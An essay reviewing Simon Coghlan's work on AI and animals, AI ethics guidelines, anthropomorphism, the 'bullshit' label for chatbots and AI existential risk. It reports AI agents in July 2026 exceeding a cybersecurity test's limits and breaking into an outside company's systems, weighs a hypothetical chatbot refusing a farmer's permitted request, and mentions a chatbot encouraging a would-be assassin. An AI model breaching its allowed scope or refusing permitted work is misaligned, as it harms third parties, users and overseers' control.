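The philosopher Leonie Bossert replied in *Benefitting Nonhuman Animals with AI* (2023) that exploring how AI could give animals good lives is as important as examining how it could harm them. She proposed expanding the harms framework to cover benefits too. She feared that a framework built around harm might encourage a reductionist view of animals, in which a good life is just one without suffering. The framework's category of foregone benefits doesn't fully answer her objection, because its examples are mostly ways to stop hurting animals, such as replacing experiments on them.

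In *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2024) concede that "do no harm" is an inadequate account of what we owe animals and that a benefits framework would be a valuable addition. But they deny that their own framework is reductionist, because they count the absence of good things, such as play or companionship, as a harm.

They also give three reasons for listing harms separately. A vet has a professional duty to help animals, whereas a technology company may have no such duty but still have a strong duty not to make them worse off. Governments are increasingly regulating AI through risk assessments, so regulators can use a list of risks to animals. AI developers already talk a great deal about benefits, which could lead people to expand AI's use without looking hard at the harms.

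Coghlan and Parker's argument about regulation is convincing, but their argument about duties is harder to reconcile with their broad idea of harm. They define harming an individual as making it worse off than it is "or would otherwise be". If a company decides not to build something that would have improved animals' lives, those animals are arguably worse off than they would otherwise have been. The strength of the company's duty then depends on whether we say it harmed the animals or merely failed to help them. They acknowledge that utilitarians, among others, may reject the idea that duties to help are weaker than duties not to harm.

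### What the guidelines leave out

Hundreds of organisations have published ethical guidelines for AI. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) argue that such guidelines should cover sentient animals. The paper cites previous research for its claim that most guidelines omit animals, and looks at some prominent examples. Reeva Lederman had earlier worked with Coghlan on the study of robots in care homes.

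The G20's guidelines don't mention animals, and neither do Microsoft's or Google's. The Australian government refers to "human, societal and environmental wellbeing", which could include animals but needn't. UNESCO mentions animal welfare in the preamble to its recommendation. The engineers' association IEEE refers to animals in the introduction to a document of about 250 pages, but leaves them out of its ethical principles.

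The Montréal Declaration is an exception. Its first principle is that AI must permit the growth of the wellbeing of "all sentient beings". Under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, developers should also consider risks to animals. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 left animals out, but a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 to accompany it lists risks to "non-human welfare" among those companies should consider.

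Coghlan and colleagues want guidelines to say plainly that many animals are sentient and have value in their own right, to give examples of both harms and benefits, and to extend familiar principles such as safety and transparency to animals. They also want the organisations that write the guidelines to consult welfare scientists and animal advocates. A more ambitious proposal is to create bodies, somewhat like the committees that review animal experiments, to act as guardians of animal datasets and of AI models trained for uses such as farming and veterinary medicine.

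Most of the paper answers objections, and the hardest to answer comes from people who think AI ethics guidelines are useless or even harmful. Companies can use voluntary promises to look responsible and put off real regulation. In one study the paper cites, reading ethical guidance made no immediate difference to how engineers and students answered questions about technology. Coghlan and his colleagues accept that companies may misuse guidelines, but think the risk is worth taking because people overlook animals so easily. A public commitment also gives employees something to hold a company to, as when Google's staff cited its pledges in their protest against its work on military AI.

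Coghlan and colleagues add that voluntary guidelines are sometimes written into law. Their European example only modestly supports this, since the 2019 guidelines included animals, the binding Act left them out, and a voluntary code included them again. They expect many companies to take animals seriously only when enforceable rules require it. The paper cites Parker's research on this point, and she and others at CAIDE also work on the legal side of the subject.

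### How much concern should AI have for animals?

Guidelines are instructions for people who build and use AI, whereas AI alignment is the attempt to make the systems themselves act on intended goals and values. Developers usually have human values in mind. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Animals can't take part, so their interests count only if the raters, or the company instructing them, care about animals.

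*AI Alignment* (2025), by Tse, Singer, Adrià Rodriguez Moret and Soenke Ziesche, assumes that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so doesn't involve significant costs. It concludes that developers have strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a "basic level of concern" for animal welfare. The authors explain how developers could do this and recommend policies for companies and governments. They also argue that the usual alignment methods take no account of animals. In a passage quoted in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), they predict that language models will therefore spread "harmful attitudes towards non-human animals".

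Their premise is much weaker than Singer's own principle of equal consideration, and many people who eat meat could accept it. That makes the proposal easier for an AI company to accept, but it also limits what the proposal can require, because much of the harm people do to animals is inexpensive and convenient for them, and stopping it would involve some sacrifice.

Coghlan and Parker raised this sort of worry in a 2026 commentary. They argued that basic concern is sometimes too little, and that developers can feasibly do more for animals and should. Coghlan had once made Singer his main example of how not to think about animals, and he was now asking for more on their behalf than Singer and his co-authors had. But he and Singer had also co-written "A bolder One Health" in 2021. The paper urged the One Health movement, which treats human, animal and environmental health as connected, to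 widen its moral concern beyond human interests.

The four authors replied the same year. According to Rodriguez Moret's summary in *Research*, they argue that giving animals' interests adequate consideration requires developers to go beyond basic alignment as progress becomes "both feasible and desirable". They therefore present basic concern as a starting point. Coghlan and Parker can hardly object to going further over time, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to demand now.

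Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot to design a shed for twice as many chickens. A model with basic concern would presumably suggest inexpensive improvements, such as better ventilation, and then help. A model with more concern might explain what crowding does to the birds and propose a smaller flock, even though this would cost the farmer money, or it might refuse to help. Developers could probably train a model to do any of these things, but farmers might switch to a competitor's chatbot if it refused. Whether a stronger standard is "feasible" therefore depends on whether the word means only technically possible or also acceptable to customers and companies.

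In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, published in April, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on synthetic documents favourable to animal welfare. It scored 55.7% on an animal-harm benchmark, against 44.8% for a similar model trained on documents about urban density. This suggests that developers can shift how a model reasons about animals with fairly few resources, but not that the change would last in a large commercial model or protect actual animals. In a related test, the documents' advantage over question-and-answer training disappeared after 5,000 samples of ordinary training.

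The word "desirable" is at least as difficult. A stronger standard might be undesirable because it would provoke a backlash and leave animals with nothing, or because it would burden people too much. The first reason is tactical, and Coghlan has accepted such reasons. In the paper on guidelines, he, Parker and Lederman allow that an organisation may choose a moderate position to win support even if a stronger one is right. The second reason depends on how much animals matter compared with people, and a gradual timetable doesn't settle that question.

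The 2023 paper warned that AI could "lock in" industrial farming, because the harm done by large automated farms is harder to reduce once companies have built them. If AI systems with only basic concern for animals help design those farms over the next decade, a more demanding standard may come only after they are built. But a demanding standard wouldn't stop companies from building them if no company adopted it.

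## What language models are and whether AI threatens human survival

Developers could train a chatbot to speak up for chickens even if it felt nothing for them. Coghlan assumes that machines have no feelings. Many researchers agree, but they think anthropomorphism (treating something nonhuman as if it were human) often involves a false belief, even if fleeting or subconscious, that a robot or chatbot has feelings. In 2024 Coghlan argued that anthropomorphism of this kind may be "a popular myth".

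### Feeling sorry for machines

Supporters of the common view cite how people behave. A colonel condemned a military test as "inhumane" because it blew the legs off a mine-detecting robot. Some owners feel guilty about putting a robot back in its box. Coghlan accepts that people do these things but doubts that this behavior shows what they believe.

Some researchers suggest that people willingly suspend their disbelief, like a child who says her doll is upset. But the child is pretending, and has to use her imagination because the doll's face shows no emotion. People don't need that effort to sympathize with a robot that cries and writhes when somebody beats it. Coghlan also doubts that most children who play like this are deceived about their dolls.

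A more popular explanation is that people project human feelings onto anything that looks or acts slightly human. Coghlan responds with a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of a circle and some triangles moving around. Most viewers described the shapes as angry, jealous or afraid, for example, but they probably didn't think a triangle could really be jealous. If people respond to robots in the same way, their emotional language doesn't prove that they falsely believe robots have feelings.

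Kate Darling and others compare robots with animals and think we project feelings onto both. Coghlan denies that we ordinarily project feelings onto animals. Robert Sparrow, a critic of robot pets, noted that dogs provide some of our standard examples of loyalty, so loyalty was never a purely human concept that we later applied to dogs. Coghlan borrows this point and thinks the same is true of pain, fear and joy. His doctoral thesis had given animals a smaller part in forming our concepts, since it traced the concepts for an inner life to human living.

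Coghlan's own explanation draws on how people respond to fiction. In the film *Sleepless in Seattle*, a woman weeps as she describes how Terry, the heroine of an old romance, is hit by a car. The men listening are unmoved, and she begins to laugh at herself. She was absorbed in the story for a while, but she never believed that Terry was a real person who suffered. Coghlan thinks people can call a wailing robot sad, and feel sorry for it, in much the same way. Critics object that we can hug a robot or argue with it, unlike a character in a film. He replies that puppets also have bodies and respond unpredictably to an audience, but nobody thinks they have feelings.

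The comparison is less convincing for chatbots. One sign that the woman doesn't believe in Terry is that she doesn't try to comfort Terry, whereas people apologise to chatbots and confide in them, and the chatbots answer. Coghlan admits that chatbots may be different, and that some vulnerable people may develop real delusions about them. But he says that stronger emotional reactions, similar brain activity or even people's own reports would not be enough to prove the common view. He is right that such evidence needs interpreting, but it is hard to see what would persuade him, and his comparison with fiction is also only one interpretation of how people behave.

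Much of the practical danger remains even if he is right, because people can become dependent on a machine, or trust it too much, without thinking it has feelings. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who spent weeks in December 2021 telling a companion chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot assured him that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors had diagnosed Chail with delusions, so his case is weak evidence of what most users believe. But such encouragement could strengthen someone's resolve whether or not they thought the chatbot was conscious.

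### Is ChatGPT "bullshit"?

A large language model produces text by calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, then adding one and repeating the process. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then usually adjust it using human feedback. This basic procedure doesn't check whether its sentences are true, although developers can add tools such as web search.

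Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, conclude that language models are indifferent to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech with this indifference "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only that indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and may produce the hard kind too if its design gives it something like intentions.

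They dislike the usual word for a model's false statements, "hallucinations", because it suggests that the model is trying to describe the world and has misperceived it. In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true.

Coghlan and the philosopher David Gunkel replied in 2025. According to Osler, they pointed out that "bullshit" is just as anthropomorphic as the language its supporters often want to avoid, since bullshitters are people. Gunkel and Coghlan accept human metaphors and judge each one by how well it helps people understand the dangers of these systems. They think "hallucination" and "confabulation" do this better than "bullshit". Patients with memory disorders confabulate when they fill a gap with an invented memory and believe it. This fits Coghlan's view that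 we can call a robot sad without believing that it feels anything.

Their preferred words also have drawbacks. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional lapse in a system that normally perceives things correctly, which might encourage people to trust its other answers. "Bullshit" at least conveys that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms and argue that the metaphor shouldn't be drawn from the human mind. The question was still open in September 2026, when the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) set out the same competing labels. Osler sensibly suggests using several metaphors, because each draws attention to different features.

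The political theorist Andrew Routledge makes a more basic complaint in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025). He says that three earlier replies to Hicks and his co-authors, including Gunkel and Coghlan's, either don't meet the argument on its own terms or do so only in part. "In part" seems fairer to Gunkel and Coghlan. Hicks and his co-authors claimed that their label was both more accurate and more useful than the alternatives. Showing that another metaphor is more useful answers the claim about usefulness, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT fits Frankfurt's definition.

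In a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Routledge argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that soft bullshit doesn't require a motive. Routledge's other argument is harder for them to answer, because he denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass only follows the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

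How well a model tracks the truth in this indirect way depends on its training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback consistently increased every kind of bullshit the paper measured, such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims, apparently because people reward answers that sound good. This finding supports Fisher's reply in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024) that language models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. It also suggests that "bullshit" is more useful as a name for particular faults that developers can measure and reduce than as a verdict on everything a model writes.

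Suspicion of AI can also harm people who haven't used it. In July 2025 Coghlan and a co-author, Lucy Sparrow, wrote about artists wrongly accused of using AI. This distrust can be hard to dispel, since an artist may have no record of making a picture by hand. Writers have the same problem. When Routledge published Coghlan's defence of chatbots against the "bullshit" label, one of the first readers to comment asked which AI program had written it.

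### Five experts on human survival

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. In October 2025 The Conversation asked Coghlan and four other experts whether AI poses one, and three of the five said no (*Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). The article introduced their answers with the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades.

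Coghlan saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI capable of devastating the world was coming any time soon. The fears and hype at the time came from advances in language models, which predict what text is likely to satisfy a user. He said many experts think the intelligence of such systems is impressive in its own way but seriously limited, because they "lack a reliable capacity for logical, factual and conceptual understanding". In these respects AI couldn't understand, and so couldn't act, as humans do. He accepted that a technological breakthrough might overcome these limits, but said nobody should assume it would.

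He also worried that too much emphasis on speculative threats could draw attention away from harms that AI was already doing, such as biased automated decisions, job losses and copyright infringement. It could also distract people from genuine existential dangers such as climate change, to which AI's heavy energy use may contribute.

Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability, also answered no. He called current systems "stochastic parrots", whose pattern-matching only simulates intelligence, and said that any existential risk comes from human decisions. Sarah Vivienne Bentley, a researcher in responsible innovation, said no because people write, fund and regulate the code, so any threat comes from them. The AI professor Seyedali Mirjalili answered yes, although he too worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI acting alone. He feared that military AI would reduce human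 control over weapons, start an arms race and perhaps lead to a world war. Bentley and Mirjalili both saw people as the main source of danger, and differed mainly on whether to count that danger as a risk from AI.

The best reason for thinking that AI threatens human survival came from Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence. She argued that as AI becomes more capable, people can misuse it on a larger scale and it can erode human control. Neither danger requires superintelligence. She also cited surveys in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of about 5% for an extinction-level outcome this century.

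Snoswell and Shafiabady disagree about what current systems can do. Coghlan also disagrees with Shafiabady, partly about what counts as a risk. Someone who sees little evidence of danger soon but can't rule out a breakthrough could, without contradiction, put the chance of catastrophe this century at 5%. Most people would consider a 5% chance of collapse unacceptable for a bridge, and this risk would apply to everyone alive.

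### Coghlan's answer a year later

Logical understanding now looks like the weakest example of the abilities Coghlan thought language models lacked. By late 2026 AI had produced proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. Coghlan did say *reliable*, and a proof is an unusually weak test of reliability, because a model can fail many times and still succeed if somebody can check the final argument. But a system that finds such proofs has much more than a superficial ability to imitate reasoning, so this part of his answer needs revising.

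His doubts about factual understanding have held up better. AI can contribute to mathematical breakthroughs, but when some leading models lack the information to answer a factual question, they still often give a confident guess instead of indicating that they can't answer.

Neither the proofs nor the guessing rates can show whether a model has conceptual understanding. The proofs are impressive evidence for someone who thinks understanding is an ability to use ideas correctly in new situations, but they need not persuade someone who thinks it requires consciousness or a life among the things that words describe. Coghlan's remark that language models make pattern-based predictions doesn't settle the question either, because the dispute is partly over whether a system that works by prediction could understand anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds this problem in common arguments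 that language models lack minds, which tend to assume what they are supposed to prove.

Whether AI understands as humans do may not matter much for human survival, because a system doesn't need human understanding to do something dangerous that its developers tried to prevent. Coghlan, however, reasoned that AI can't understand as humans do and "thus cannot act" as they do.

In July 2026 AI agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and broke into an outside company's systems. A break-in is very far from human extinction, and Coghlan could still call a world-destroying AI speculative. It is harder to call loss of control speculative, at least on a small scale. The incident supports Shafiabady's argument more than it supports a forecast of imminent superintelligence, which her argument never depended on.

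The break-in also weakens Coghlan's point about distraction, because keeping control of AI agents is now a present problem as well as a future one. Even if talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions or climate change, that is a reason to talk about it less, and it doesn't make extinction less likely. Shafiabady called for rigorous testing before companies deploy a system and for independent evaluation as AI becomes more capable, and both could reveal biased decisions as well as dangerous abilities. In his own work on animals, Coghlan calls for AI ethics to cover a neglected subject without dropping the others.

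He doesn't seem to have returned to the question in public since October 2025, so it is unclear whether he would regard AI's recent successes in mathematics as the breakthrough he declined to rule out.
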